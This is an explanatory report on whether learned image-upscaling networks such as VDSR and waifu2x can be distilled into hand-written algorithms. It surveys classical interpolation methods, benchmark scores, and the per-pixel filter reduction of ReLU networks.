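# Distilling a learned image-upscaling network into a hand-written algorithm

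## Image upscaling, the two networks, and what counts as a hand-written version

Image upscaling, or super-resolution, means estimating a larger image from a smaller one. It is used in television, medical imaging, satellite imaging and surveillance. For a long time people did it with short formulas derived by hand, the most familiar being bicubic interpolation. Neural networks have done it better since about 2014. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. During training, a computer adjusts the constants in that arithmetic over many example images until the output is close to the right answer.

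Two of these networks, VDSR and waifu2x, are small and free to download. Their downloads contain hundreds of thousands of constants but no explanation of them, whereas bicubic interpolation has a derivation that fits on a page. Distilling such a network into a hand-written algorithm would mean explaining it with a working program that enlarges images as the network does, but in steps a person can read. Whether this is possible depends largely on what counts as matching the network.

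### Why upscaling has no unique answer

Shrinking an image throws information away. Suppose a program halves the width and height of an image by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, and one pixel of the small image has grey level 100 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The original block may have held four pixels of 100, or two of 0 and two of 200 in any arrangement. For this one pixel, there are 8,752,741 possible blocks of whole-number grey levels that average exactly 100.

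Dong, Loy and colleagues (2015), in *Image Super-Resolution Using Deep Convolutional Networks*, call upscaling "inherently ill-posed" because many large images can correspond to the same small one. *Real-Time Single Image and Video Super-Resolution* (2016) describes it as a one-to-many mapping, made workable by the assumption that much of the fine detail in an image is redundant and so constrained by the coarse image. For example, a diagonal edge in the small image very probably continues as a clean diagonal edge in the large one. Every upscaler needs some built-in assumptions about what images look like to select one large image from the many candidates.

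The expectation behind bicubic interpolation is that brightness varies smoothly from pixel to pixel. *Efficient upsampling for tensor-network and quantum-state encoded functions* (2026) gives the usual form of the rule, which Robert Keys published in 1981. Along one row, each new pixel is a weighted sum of the four nearest original pixels, two on either side. The weight of an original pixel depends only on its distance r from the new one, measured in original pixels:

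- 1.5r³ − 2.5r² + 1 where r is less than 1
- −0.5r³ + 2.5r² − 4r + 2 where r lies between 1 and 2
- zero beyond that.

When an image doubles in size, a new pixel normally sits a quarter of the way from one original pixel to the next. The four distances are then 1.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.75, and the weights are −0.070, 0.867, 0.227 and −0.023, which add up to 1. The program applies the rule along the rows and then down the columns, so each new pixel depends on a 4×4 block of 16 original pixels.

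The rule handles edges poorly. When a row of pixels changes abruptly from 50 to 200, the enlarged row reads 50, 46, 39, 80, 170, 211, 204, 200. The step has become a ramp, which looks blurred, and the negative weights have added a dark fringe on one side and a bright one on the other. The rule uses the same weights for edges, gradual changes in brightness and patches of grass.

### Convolution, ReLU and receptive field

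The basic operation in both networks is convolution. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides over the image. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum to the matching position in a new image. Dong and colleagues note in a footnote that bicubic interpolation is also a convolution.

A layer of a network applies many filters, each of which produces one output image, or channel. Each filter in the next layer reads all of these channels, so a 3×3 filter that reads 64 channels has 3×3×64 = 576 weights. Each filter also adds a constant, its bias. The result passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Dong and colleagues write the first layer as max(0, W₁ ∗ Y + B₁), where Y is the input image, W₁ the filters, B₁ the biases and ∗ convolution.

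Without ReLUs, the network would be a fixed linear formula like bicubic interpolation, because consecutive convolutions collapse into a single convolution with a larger filter. Twenty layers of 3×3 filters would amount to one 41×41 filter, the same at every pixel. With ReLUs between the convolutions, each unit switches on or off depending on the surrounding image. The activation pattern is the record of which units are on and which are off for a given input. For a fixed activation pattern, only multiplication and addition remain, so each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels plus a constant. The weights in that sum form the effective filter, which changes from place to place and from image to image.

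The receptive field is the block of input pixels that can influence one output pixel. For bicubic interpolation it is 4×4. SRCNN, the three-layer network from Dong and colleagues, uses 9×9, 1×1 and 5×5 filters, so its receptive field is 9 + 5 − 1 = 13 pixels on each side.

### PSNR and what a decibel is worth

Researchers test an upscaler by shrinking a large image, enlarging it again with the upscaler and comparing the result with the original. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For 8-bit images it equals 20 × log₁₀(255 / e), where e is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the two images, in grey levels. A higher score means a smaller error.

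*Accurate Image Super-Resolution Using Very Deep Convolutional Networks* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2015), which introduced VDSR, reports scores for twofold enlargement on Set5, a standard set of five test images. Bicubic interpolation reaches 33.66 dB and VDSR reaches 37.53 dB. Solving the PSNR formula for the typical error e gives e = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20), which is about 5.3 grey levels for bicubic interpolation and 3.4 for VDSR. These conversions are approximate because the published scores are averages over the five images. The 3.87 dB gap means that VDSR's typical error is about a third smaller and its squared error is smaller by a factor of 2.4. Most of the error is at edges and in texture, where people look.

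Dong and colleagues point out that training a network to minimise squared error favours a high PSNR, a score they describe as "at least partially related" to how good an image looks. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the guess with the least expected squared error is 100, even though 100 is certainly wrong. A network trained this way therefore tends to produce something close to the average of the plausible images, which tends to be a little soft.

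### VDSR

VDSR (very deep super-resolution) works on brightness alone, because human vision is more sensitive to detail in brightness than in colour. Enlarging a colour image takes six steps.

1. A conversion splits the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Bicubic interpolation enlarges the colour channels, and the network never touches them.
2. Bicubic interpolation enlarges the brightness channel to the final size. This blurry image is the network's input.
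3. The first layer applies 64 filters of size 3×3, each followed by a ReLU, and produces 64 channels of the same size as the input.
4. Layers 2 to 19 each apply 64 filters of size 3×3×64, again with ReLUs.
5. Layer 20 applies a single filter of size 3×3×64 with no ReLU. Its output is the residual, a correction for every pixel, which may be positive or negative.
6. The program adds the residual to the blurry image from step 2.

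Before each convolution the program surrounds the channels with a border of zeros, so that nothing shrinks on the way through.

The addition at the end matters both for training and for rewriting the network by hand. Kim and colleagues compared a 10-layer network that predicts the residual with one that has to output the whole image. With a high initial learning rate, the residual version reached 36.90 dB after ten passes through the training data, while the other reached 27.42 dB. After eighty passes, the residual version's lead had narrowed to 1.39 dB. Someone rewriting VDSR can also start from bicubic interpolation, which is already a readable program, so only the correction needs explaining. For most pixels the correction is small or close to zero.

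If every filter has a bias, the network has 665,921 parameters. Layer 1 has 64 filters of 9 weights and 64 biases, or 640 parameters. Each of the eighteen middle layers has 64 filters of 576 weights and 64 biases, or 36,928 parameters, for a total of 664,704. The last layer has 576 weights and one bias, or 577 parameters. Because the channels stay at full size throughout, each weight is used in one multiplication for every output pixel, whereas bicubic interpolation needs only sixteen multiplications per pixel.

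The receptive field grows by one pixel in each direction with every layer, so it measures (2D + 1)×(2D + 1) after D layers, or 41×41 after twenty. Those 1,681 pixels carry less information than the same number of original pixels would, because they belong to the bicubic enlargement. At twofold enlargement, they are all computed from a 24×24 block of pixels in the small image.

Kim and colleagues trained the network on 291 images, plus rotated and mirrored copies, in about four hours on one graphics card. The same constants work for twofold, threefold and fourfold enlargement because the training images covered all three factors. A network trained on only one factor did badly at the others.

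### waifu2x

waifu2x began as one developer's tool for enlarging drawings. Ecosyste.ms' *Image Super-Resolution for Anime-Style Art*, a catalogue entry for the code, dates the repository to 17 May 2015 and records 27,842 users who had bookmarked it by April 2025. Loy, one of the four people behind SRCNN, recalls that it drew over 10,000 retweets in its first summer, and that the programmer John Resig used it to enlarge tiny scans of Japanese prints.

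Nagadomi, who developed *waifu2x*, names SRCNN as its inspiration and reports training it on 6,000 noise-free, high-resolution PNG images. The program can double the size of an image, remove noise at any of four strengths, or do both at once, with separate constants for drawings and photographs. The noise is mostly the damage that JPEG compression leaves around lines. An independent PyTorch version, also called *Waifu2x*, imitates this damage in training by saving clean images as lower-quality JPEGs. The model that only enlarges is a simpler target for a rewrite, because a network that removes noise must also distinguish specks that are detail from specks that are noise.

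The workhorse of the original repository is a seven-layer network with the name upconv_7. Its layers are as follows.

| Layer | Filters | Size of each filter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3×3×3 | 448 |
| 2 | 32 | 3×3×16 | 4,640 |
| 3 | 64 | 3×3×32 | 18,496 |
| 4 | 128 | 3×3×64 | 73,856 |
| 5 | 128 | 3×3×128 | 147,584 |
| 6 | 256 | 3×3×128 | 295,168 |
| 7 | 3 | 4×4×256 | 12,288 |

The sum is 552,480, which matches the count in *Waifu2x*. The first six layers end in a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1 where an ordinary ReLU would set them to zero. Like an ordinary ReLU, it switches between two cases depending on the sign of its input. Layer 7 runs a convolution in reverse. It spreads each pixel of the 256 channels over a 4×4 patch of the output, moving two output pixels each time, which doubles the image's width and height.

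upconv_7 differs from VDSR in ways that affect a rewrite. It reads the small image directly, in full colour, and does the enlarging itself in the last layer. It adds nothing back at the end, so its weights have to carry the easy part of the picture as well as the fine detail, and anyone reading them must first separate the two. Its view is also narrower, at 14×14 pixels of the small image.

The name waifu2x now covers several other models. The original repository also holds vgg_7, a plain seven-layer network without an enlarging layer, and a cascaded U-Net, a design that shrinks its channels partway through and then expands them again. Development has since moved to a new repository, *nunif*, where nagadomi describes the photo models as GAN-based, meaning that the upscaler is trained against a second network that learns to tell its output from real photographs. The release notes mirrored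 on SourceForge date the conversion of the old models to November 2022. They list new "swin_unet" models for drawings, photographs and scanned art between January and May 2023, and a fix to the U-Net for drawings in May 2025. The swin_unet models rely on attention, a mechanism that convolutional networks like VDSR lack. A claim to have rewritten "waifu2x" is therefore unclear unless it names the model, and upconv_7 is the sensible choice because it is the closest to VDSR in size and kind.

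### Quality match, output match and mechanism match

Someone who sets out to rewrite VDSR by hand might be aiming at any of three things.

The least demanding aim is a quality match, in which the new program scores as well as the network when both are compared with the true images. Such a program is a good upscaler, but it may be unrelated to VDSR, and the two outputs need not agree. If both have a typical error of 3.4 grey levels on the same picture and their errors are unrelated, the outputs differ by about 4.8 levels, nearly as much as bicubic interpolation differs from the true image. In practice the errors would overlap, since any upscaler loses some of the same detail, but the score alone is not enough to tell by how much.

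An output match requires the new program to give the same image as the network, including errors such as VDSR's smearing of a distant railing. The match needs a tolerance, because even direct copies of a network can produce slightly different images. *Waifu2x* reports that loading the original constants of upconv_7 into the PyTorch version gave scores very close to those of another port, but the images were "not identical". A sensible standard for 8-bit images might be a typical difference below half a grey level, or a PSNR above about 54 dB between the two outputs.

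The most demanding aim is a mechanism match, in which the steps of the program correspond to steps inside the network. Two programs can return the same output for every input but compute it differently, as merge sort and quicksort do when they sort a list of numbers. If the rewritten upscaler measures the direction of an edge, a mechanism match requires some part of VDSR to compute that direction and later layers to use it.

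A complete mechanism match implies an output match, and an output match implies a quality match. The reverse is not true, so evidence for a weaker match should not count as evidence for a stronger one.

### Hand-written rules and fitted constants

A program can meet all three aims, matching VDSR perfectly in quality, output and mechanism, simply by copying the network. litert-community's *VDSR*, a version of the network for phones, is a program of this kind. It consists of twenty convolutions and one addition, and its constants fill a 2.68-megabyte file. A competent programmer could write out the operations in an afternoon without learning anything more about upscaling.

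Such a program lacks hand-written rules, which are steps whose logic a person wrote and can state in words. It consists almost entirely of fitted constants, which are numbers that a computer derived from example images. Bicubic interpolation is the opposite extreme. Keys derived its coefficients, such as 1.5 and −2.5, without using photographs, from requirements set in advance: the curve must pass through the original pixels, its slope must not jump, and the error must shrink quickly as the pixels get closer together.

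Most realistic rewrites would combine hand-written rules with fitted constants. A rule such as "if the edge is strong, average along it and not across it" is hand-written, but the threshold for "strong" may well be fitted. One fitted threshold leaves the algorithm readable, but ten thousand would make it as hard to understand as the original network. A fair description of any rewritten upscaler therefore includes its rules, the number of fitted constants, and whether a person can explain what each group of constants is for.

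Naming the steps is not enough either. Dong and colleagues describe the three layers of SRCNN as patch extraction, non-linear mapping and reconstruction, and show that sparse coding, an older method with separately designed stages, fits the same layout. These names describe each layer's purpose, but not which patterns the trained filters respond to or how the middle layer combines them. A hand-written version would have to specify both.

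### Compiling a network back into code

AI safety researchers have been discussing how to turn a trained network into readable code since at least 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), posted that November by the researcher Evan Hubinger, describes the outlook of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Olah confirmed in the comments that the account was fairly accurate. He pictured a kind of reverse compilation. A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions for a machine, and this process would instead turn a network into readable code. The result might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. Olah believed that networks learn meaningful features, and that someone willing to inspect every neuron could work them all out.

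Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked in the comments whether "faithful" code had to behave identically on every input or only capture the important elements. Dai doubted that either would work, since a network computes with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel is discrete. Dai also asked for the earliest meaningful test and suggested a toy network of a hundred neurons.

Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team who was speaking only for himself, replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. Rounding in computer arithmetic makes exact agreement nearly impossible. Goh's working definition was an interpretable network that is a drop-in replacement for the original "with no impact on final accuracy". This allows rounding the weights and deleting those that make no difference, but it excludes simplified stand-ins. Goh wrote that the team was not interested "in creating interpretable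 approximations of the original network". On Dai's other doubt, Goh answered that people can understand numerical algorithms perfectly well, and gave the example of SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive points in images.

Goh's definition suits the image classifiers the team was studying, whose accuracy is the share of pictures they label correctly, but it fits an upscaler less well. The nearest equivalent of "no impact on final accuracy" is an equal PSNR, which is only a quality match and could be met by a program that doesn't resemble VDSR. The refusal of approximations and the edits Goh allowed both suggest a stricter standard, since a network with rounded or deleted weights still works through the same steps. Read as a whole, the reply requires a mechanism match but allows small differences in the output. The reply on numerical code applies to upscaling unchanged, because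 a readable VDSR would be a numerical algorithm, much like SIFT.

### Why upscaling makes a convenient test case

According to evhub, Olah saw four uses for this sort of understanding. Developers could check a system for faults before release, design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error, and give feedback during training on how a network reaches its answers. People could also use a trained network as a microscope, studying it to learn what it had picked up about its subject. This last use applies directly to image upscaling, because people could learn from a readable VDSR something about how fine detail depends on coarse detail in pictures.

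Upscaling also avoids several of the usual obstacles to rewriting a network by hand. VDSR contains only convolutions, ReLUs and one addition, and it keeps no memory and processes no language. Each output pixel depends on a bounded patch of the image, so an investigator can study one patch at a time. Any large picture can be shrunk to make a new test case with a known answer. Bicubic interpolation, a readable program, already does part of the job.

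The networks' small size may help less than it appears to. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to read, mid-sized models to be confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead, and much larger models to have fairly clear concepts. The evidence came from image classifiers, where the newer InceptionV1 seemed easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. It is uncertain where VDSR, which has twenty layers and does not need to recognise objects, falls in this range. If it falls in the confusing middle, a faithful program may be harder to read than the parameter count suggests.

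## How far hand-written upscalers fall short of trained ones

Some hand-written upscalers developed after bicubic interpolation adapt to edges much as a network does. If one of them scored as well as VDSR, nobody would need to look inside the network to match its quality. Published scores suggest that the hand-written upscalers with no fitted constants still fall well short of VDSR, although nobody seems to have compared them directly with it on a large set of pictures.

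### Lanczos interpolation

Lanczos interpolation works like bicubic interpolation but reaches further. Claude Duchon introduced it in 1979 and named it after the mathematician Cornelius Lanczos. The weight of an original pixel at distance x is:

L(x) = sinc(x) × sinc(x/a) where x is less than a, and zero beyond, with sinc(x) = sin(πx) / (πx)

In theory, sinc(x) is the perfect filter for a signal with no detail finer than the pixel grid can hold, but it extends forever. The second factor, sinc(x/a), fades it to zero at distance a, usually 2 or 3. With a = 3, a new pixel a quarter of the way from one original pixel to the next uses six pixels of the row, with weights 0.030, −0.133, 0.890, 0.270, −0.068 and 0.007. Before rounding, these add up to 0.997, so programs usually divide by the total to keep flat areas at the right brightness. Edges still get halos, and the weights are still the same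 everywhere in the image.

*mpv Resampling*, by Artoriuz, compares upscalers for the video player mpv. Lanczos scored 36.51 dB, against 34.16 dB for bilinear interpolation, which blends only the nearest pixels. Two upscalers with fitted constants scored higher. FSRCNNX, a small network, reached 39.07 dB, and a version of RAVU reached 39.41 dB. In *mpv prescalers*, bjin describes RAVU as inspired by RAISR, which chooses from a table of fitted filters. A better fixed formula therefore improved the score in this test, but Lanczos still fell more than 2.5 dB short of both fitted upscalers.

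### Edge-directed interpolation

The obvious improvement is to change the weights near edges. *New Edge-Directed Interpolation* (Li and Orchard, 2001) does this without training images. The method, often called NEDI, doubles an image's width and height in three steps.

1. The program spreads the original pixels out so that they occupy every other row and column of the large image.
2. It fills the middle of each square of four originals with a weighted sum of those four pixels.
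3. It fills the remaining gaps from the four nearest pixels above, below, left and right. This is the same calculation turned by 45 degrees, at a smaller spacing.

The program works out the four weights afresh for each new pixel near an edge. Around that pixel it takes an 8×8 window of original pixels, whose values it already knows, and finds the weights that best predict each of them from its own four diagonal neighbours in the small image. In matrix form the answer is

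w = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy

where y lists the 64 known pixels and each row of C holds the four diagonal neighbours of one of them. CᵀC and Cᵀy are estimates of the local covariance, meaning how the brightness of nearby pixels varies together. The program then applies the same weights at half the distance, on the assumption that an edge runs in the same direction at both scales. Li and Orchard call this geometric duality.

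Along a clean diagonal edge, for instance, a pixel's neighbours on the same side of the edge predict it best, so they get most of the weight. The program never measures the edge's angle. Li and Orchard avoided this because earlier methods had to round the angle to a few choices, such as horizontal, vertical or diagonal.

The calculation takes about 1,300 multiplications per pixel. Li and Orchard therefore used it only where the local variation in brightness exceeded a threshold of 8 (5% to 15% of pixels in their test images) and used bilinear interpolation elsewhere. NEDI computes its filter weights from the picture it is enlarging, so the filter changes from place to place, like the effective filter of a network, but has no fitted constants.

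Li and Orchard judged the results of their method, NEDI, by eye because they did not trust PSNR to measure jagged edges, and they found far less ringing than with bicubic interpolation. *Weighted Encoding Based Image Interpolation With Nonlocal Linear Regression Model* (2020) reports PSNR scores for NEDI that are 0.44 to 2.16 dB below those for bicubic interpolation on the common test pictures *Foreman*, *House*, *Lena*, *Cameraman* and *Monarch*. Li and Orchard had expected some loss of this kind. Where edges are as close together as the pixels, as in fine texture, shrinking the picture can create false lines, which the method then follows. They thought this would harm fidelity to the original but not the appearance of the picture.

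### Iterative back-projection

A program can also check its enlargement against the small image. If it shrinks the enlargement again, the result should equal the image it started from. Iterative back-projection, which Michal Irani and Shmuel Peleg published in 1991, turns any mismatch into a correction. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and Zhu (2018), in *Multigrid Backprojection Super–Resolution and Deep Filter Visualization*, give the update as

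e(Yₖ) = X − (Yₖ ∗ g)↓s

Yₖ₊₁ = Yₖ + e(Yₖ)↑s ∗ p

Here X is the small image, Yₖ is the enlargement after k rounds, and e is the mismatch. The filter g blurs the enlargement before ↓s drops the surplus pixels. To enlarge the mismatch, ↑s inserts zeros between its pixels and the filter p spreads each value over the gaps. Irani and Peleg proved that the mismatch shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

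Bicubic interpolation enlarges the row 50, 50, 200, 200 to 50, 46, 39, 80, 170, 211, 204, 200. If shrinking averages each pair of pixels, the enlarged row shrinks to 48, 59.5, 190.5, 202. Subtracting these averages from the original values gives mismatches of 2, −9.5, 9.5 and −2. Adding each mismatch to both pixels of its pair gives 52, 48, 29.5, 70.5, 179.5, 220.5, 202, 198, and in this simple case one round removes the mismatch completely. The step at the edge grows from 90 to 109 grey levels, which looks sharper, but the dark fringe deepens from 39 to 29.5. The root-mean-square error relative to a clean step from 50 to 200 falls from 16.1 to 14.6 grey levels.

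The clean step and the corrected row both shrink to exactly the same small row, so further rounds cannot bring the corrected row closer to the clean step. Back-projection removes candidates that contradict the small image, but which of the remaining candidates it produces depends on the enlargement it started with. It also requires knowing how the image was shrunk, which is often specified for benchmarks but not for ordinary pictures from the internet.

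### Rules for pixel art

Pixel art, the style of 1980s and 1990s video games, suits explicit rules because neighbouring pixels often have exactly the same colour. *MMPX Style-Preserving Pixel-Art Magnification* (McGuire and Gagiu, 2021) describes several rule-based upscalers. The simplest is EPX, which Eric Johnston wrote in 1992 while moving LucasArts games to the Macintosh. EPX first copies each pixel into a 2×2 block. If the original pixels above and to the left share a colour, and the ones below and to the right both differ from it, the top-left pixel of the block takes that shared colour. Three more rules do the same for the other corners. Together, the rules smooth the staircases on diagonal lines but also round off corners that should stay sharp.

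McGuire and Gagiu's own program, MMPX, adds conditions to protect sharp corners and rules for crossing lines, the tips of triangles and shallower slopes. They state the purpose of each rule in words. When two colours meet on a diagonal, for example, MMPX treats the darker one as the foreground and smooths only that side. The main part of the program is 60 lines long. MMPX would do little for a photograph, because neighbouring pixels there almost never match exactly. McGuire and Gagiu judge it by eye, and only on pixel art.

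Maxim Stepin's hqx (2003) tolerates small differences in colour. It compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, finds which ones look different, and looks up how to blend the colours for that pattern. The developer Hyllian's successor, xBR (2011), replaces the lookup table with explicit tests of colour difference. The basic version handles more slopes than EPX but leaves 45-degree lines jagged.

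### Hand-written code can be hard to read

Although a person designed hqx, its code was hard to understand. In *High quality magnification filter*, Ward asked the developers of FFmpeg, a free video toolkit, for a version of hqx. Clément Bœsch, who took on the job, called the original code "totally insane" because it spelled out every combination of differences separately. Hoping to find general rules, Bœsch wrote a program to draw all the combinations that led to each blend. Some combinations shared a pattern with a few optional differences, but others were hard to simplify. In the end, Bœsch worked from the diagrams.

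Bœsch (2014), in *avfilter*, cut 12,209 lines of code to 557. The output was bit-for-bit identical to the original's, except on one test picture where the original had a known bug. The colour comparison is easy to follow. Two pixels differ if their brightness is more than 48 levels apart, or if either of two colour channels is more than 6 or 7 levels apart. The blending rules are harder to follow. For one output pixel of the twofold version, the new code has 14 tests and a default, and the tests contain 54 patterns written as pairs of hexadecimal numbers, such as 0xbf and 0x37. The comments explain how to decode the numbers but not why a given pattern calls for a given blend. Bœsch thought that "more meaningful versions" of these functions were probably possible.

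The rewrite therefore matches the original's output almost perfectly and is 22 times shorter, but it doesn't explain the design. Stepin presumably had reasons for each blend, and they are no easier to recover from the short version than from the long one. hqx is also a much easier subject than VDSR, because its choice of blend depends on a 3×3 block of pixels and a short list of yes-or-no comparisons, whereas each output pixel of VDSR depends on a 41×41 block.

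### The gap in decibels

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues collected scores for twofold enlargement on four standard image sets: Set14 (14 mixed pictures), BSDS100 (100 photographs), Urban100 (100 pictures of buildings), and Manga109 (pictures from Japanese comics). The table shows PSNR in dB.

| Method | Set14 | BSDS100 | Urban100 | Manga109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 30.34 | 29.56 | 26.88 | 30.84 |
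| A+ | 32.40 | 31.22 | 29.23 | 35.33 |
| SRCNN | 32.29 | 31.36 | 29.52 | 35.72 |
| VDSR | 32.97 | 31.90 | 30.77 | 37.16 |
| D-DBPN | 33.85 | 32.27 | 32.70 | 39.10 |
| EDSR | 33.92 | 32.32 | 32.93 | 39.10 |
| Share of the bicubic–VDSR gap that A+ closes | 78% | 71% | 60% | 71% |

The share of the gap closed is (method − bicubic) / (network − bicubic). On Set14, A+ gains 2.06 dB over bicubic interpolation and VDSR gains 2.63 dB, so A+ closes 78% of the gap. On Urban100 the gains are 2.35 and 3.89 dB, so A+ closes 60%. The share depends somewhat on the unit because decibels are logarithmic, and it rises to about 66% on Urban100 when typical error is measured in grey levels. VDSR's wide receptive field is probably more useful on Urban100 because buildings are full of fine, repeated lines.

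A+, which dates from 2014, is itself fitted to data, so these shares do not measure what hand-written rules can do. For each patch of the small image, A+ finds the most similar stored pattern and multiplies the patch by that pattern's matrix. People designed these steps, but a computer calculated the patterns and matrices from example images. The table includes no method that adapts to edges without fitted constants.

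Scores for such methods come from separate tests. *Image interpolation using Shearlet based iterative refinement* is one source.

That 2013 paper improves an enlarged image using shearlets, a mathematically defined family of elongated patterns at many sizes and angles. On 200 photographs from the Berkeley collection, which also supplied BSDS100, the method scored 0.63 dB higher on average than a fixed filter spanning eight pixels, with gains ranging from 0.14 to 3.13 dB. VDSR beats bicubic interpolation by 2.34 dB on BSDS100, so shearlets may achieve about a quarter of VDSR's gain, though this estimate is rough because the two tests use different baselines.

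Methods that search the picture for similar patches do better. The method in *Weighted Encoding Based Image Interpolation With Nonlocal Linear Regression Model* predicts each patch partly from similar patches elsewhere in the same image. On the five pictures where NEDI did worse than bicubic interpolation, this method beat bicubic by 0.63 to 3.25 dB, with an average of 1.78 dB. That average is about two thirds of VDSR's lead on Set14, but five pictures are too few to rely on and the test conditions may differ. The evidence suggests that programs without fitted constants can close a substantial part of the gap, but they need a long calculation for every picture.

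### VDSR's place today

VDSR is no longer close to the best. EDSR, a 2017 network with 40.7 million constants, beats it by 0.95 dB on Set14 and 2.16 dB on Urban100. D-DBPN, which scores almost as well as EDSR, repeats back-projection inside a network with learned filters. Artoriuz notes in *Super Resolution Part I* that the winner of the main fourfold contest at NTIRE 2025, an annual image-restoration competition, used HAT, a 2022 design that combines convolution with attention.

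*The Tenth NTIRE 2025 Efficient Super-Resolution Challenge Report* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another NTIRE contest, which required entries to reach 26.99 dB on 200 hidden test pictures at fourfold enlargement, and then ranked them by speed, amount of arithmetic and number of constants. Forty-three teams submitted valid entries. The smallest network scored 27.00 dB with 44,000 constants, about a fifteenth of VDSR's. These scores are not comparable with the table above, because the pictures and the enlargement factor differ. Even so, a hand-written algorithm as good as VDSR would match the networks of 2015 rather than today's.

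### Anime4K

Two widely used upscalers began as hand-written programs and later adopted networks. Anime4K, which enlarges Japanese animation during playback, appeared in August 2019. Its README then described about 100 lines of code that used no machine learning and took about 3 milliseconds per frame on a graphics card. The program treats colours as heights in a landscape and repeatedly pushes pixels towards likely edges by following the slope, which makes blurred lines thinner and sharper. A later version first detects lines and sharpens only near them, to avoid sharpening textures and out-of-focus backgrounds.

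In the README, the developer also guessed that pushing pixels towards edges is "very likely what learning-based approaches are already doing under the hood", naming VDSR and waifu2x as examples. If this were true, a hundred lines of code might come close to matching how these networks work. They offered no evidence from inside either network, and published no PSNR scores because there was no true 4K animation to compare with.

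The same README called the algorithm "far from perfect" and announced a move to a hybrid with machine learning, perhaps a smaller VDSR. It attributed the difficulties to video compression damage and to studios often enlarging low-resolution drawings with simple formulas before release, which means the program has to recognise existing blur. In *Anime4K v2.1*, bloc97 added a network of 916 constants that runs before the hand-written steps. The training process included the hand-written algorithm, so the network learned to prepare pictures for it. bloc97 reported a major improvement on low-resolution animation and less loss of texture. A later Anime4K README acknowledges the creators of VDSR and credits machine-learning libraries with making the project possible.

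A tiny network improved on edge sharpening, which weakens the guess that VDSR only sharpens edges. But the network might have found a better way to sharpen edges.

### AMD's FSR

FSR (FidelityFX Super Resolution) lets a video game draw each frame at low resolution and enlarge it for the screen. FSR 1, which the chip maker AMD released in 2021, works on one frame at a time. AMD's conference talk *Temporal Upscaling* (2023) outlines how a single-frame upscaler works. For every pixel, the program examines a fixed region around it, measures the strength and direction of any edge, checks for common shapes such as corners, and adjusts its filter to suit what it finds.

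According to a side note in the talk, AMD's engineers used machine learning late in FSR's development to identify relevant features and suggest filters. They then "hand-optimized an algorithmic filter to produce a similar output" so that FSR would run faster and on cheaper hardware. This is a working precedent for turning learned filters into hand-written code, but a modest one, because AMD gave no figure for the similarity and did not claim to have reproduced the steps of the learned version.

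In *Mathematically Evaluating mpv's Upscaling Algorithms*, Artoriuz found FSR "particularly bad" on measures of pixel error such as PSNR, though it did well enough on LPIPS, which is designed to reflect how people see differences. The learned upscalers generally did better.

AMD's *FidelityFX Super Resolution 2.0* (2022) presents FSR 2 as a new technique, not built on FSR 1, that takes different inputs and draws on earlier frames. AMD argued that a single low-resolution frame lacks the information needed for thin detail. The code was still hand-written. AMD maintained that good upscaling did not require machine learning, because rival networks often only determined how to combine samples from earlier frames. In a passage quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *AMD FSR 2.0 is a more demanding higher quality upscaling upgrade*, the company added that machine learning could lack "the spark of human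 imagination". FSR 2 could also run on graphics cards without dedicated machine-learning hardware, which gave AMD a practical reason to prefer hand-written code.

Three years later, in 2025, AMD adopted a learned upscaling network in FSR 4, which it released alongside graphics cards with the hardware to run it.

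## Turning the network into an exact filter for each pixel

NEDI and FSR 1 adapt to edges by changing their filter from one pixel to the next. A trained network does this too, but its file doesn't list the filters. For any given picture, a short calculation recovers the exact weights the network used at every pixel, because the network reduces to a weighted sum once each ReLU is fixed as on or off.

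### A network with two switches

Suppose a, b and c are neighbouring pixels in a row, and a tiny network computes a new pixel y halfway between b and c:

y = b + 0.5·ReLU(b − a) − 0.5·ReLU(b − c)

Like VDSR, this network starts from a value it already has and adds a correction. The first ReLU is on when b is brighter than a, and the second is on when b is brighter than c. That gives four cases, and in each of them the formula reduces to a plain weighted sum:

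- If b > a and b > c, then y = −0.5a + b + 0.5c.
- If b > a and b ≤ c, then y = −0.5a + 1.5b.
- If b ≤ a and b > c, then y = 0.5b + 0.5c.
- If b ≤ a and b ≤ c, then y = b.

The pixels (10, 20, 40) fall under the second case, which gives −5 + 30 = 25. In reverse order, (40, 20, 10), they fall under the third, which gives 10 + 5 = 15. The original formula gives the same results, 20 + 5 − 0 = 25 and 20 + 0 − 5 = 15.

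These four lines reproduce the network exactly for every input, and a person can say what they do. Where brightness rises from left to right, the program continues the slope from a to b for another half step. Where brightness falls, it takes the midpoint of b and c. At a peak it moves b by half the difference between the two neighbours, and in a dip it copies b. The weights add up to 1 in every case, so brightening the whole row by 10 levels brightens the new pixel by 10. The four cases also make it obvious that the rule treats a rising row differently from a falling one, a flaw that is easy to miss in the ReLU formula.

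### Freezing the switches layer by layer

The same reduction works for a network of any depth. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues, who collected the benchmark scores for VDSR and its rivals, state it as the "Activation Freeze" theorem. Write the input image as a long list of pixels, x₀. A convolution is then multiplication by a large matrix W that is mostly zeros, and layer n computes

zₙ = Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ, followed by xₙ = ReLU(zₙ)

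where bₙ holds the biases. Running the picture through the network once reveals the sign of every entry of zₙ. Let Dₙ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive entry and a 0 for each of the others. For this picture, ReLU(zₙ) is the same as Dₙzₙ, so the first two layers give

x₁ = D₁W₁x₀ + D₁b₁

x₂ = D₂W₂x₁ + D₂b₂ = D₂W₂D₁W₁x₀ + D₂W₂D₁b₁ + D₂b₂

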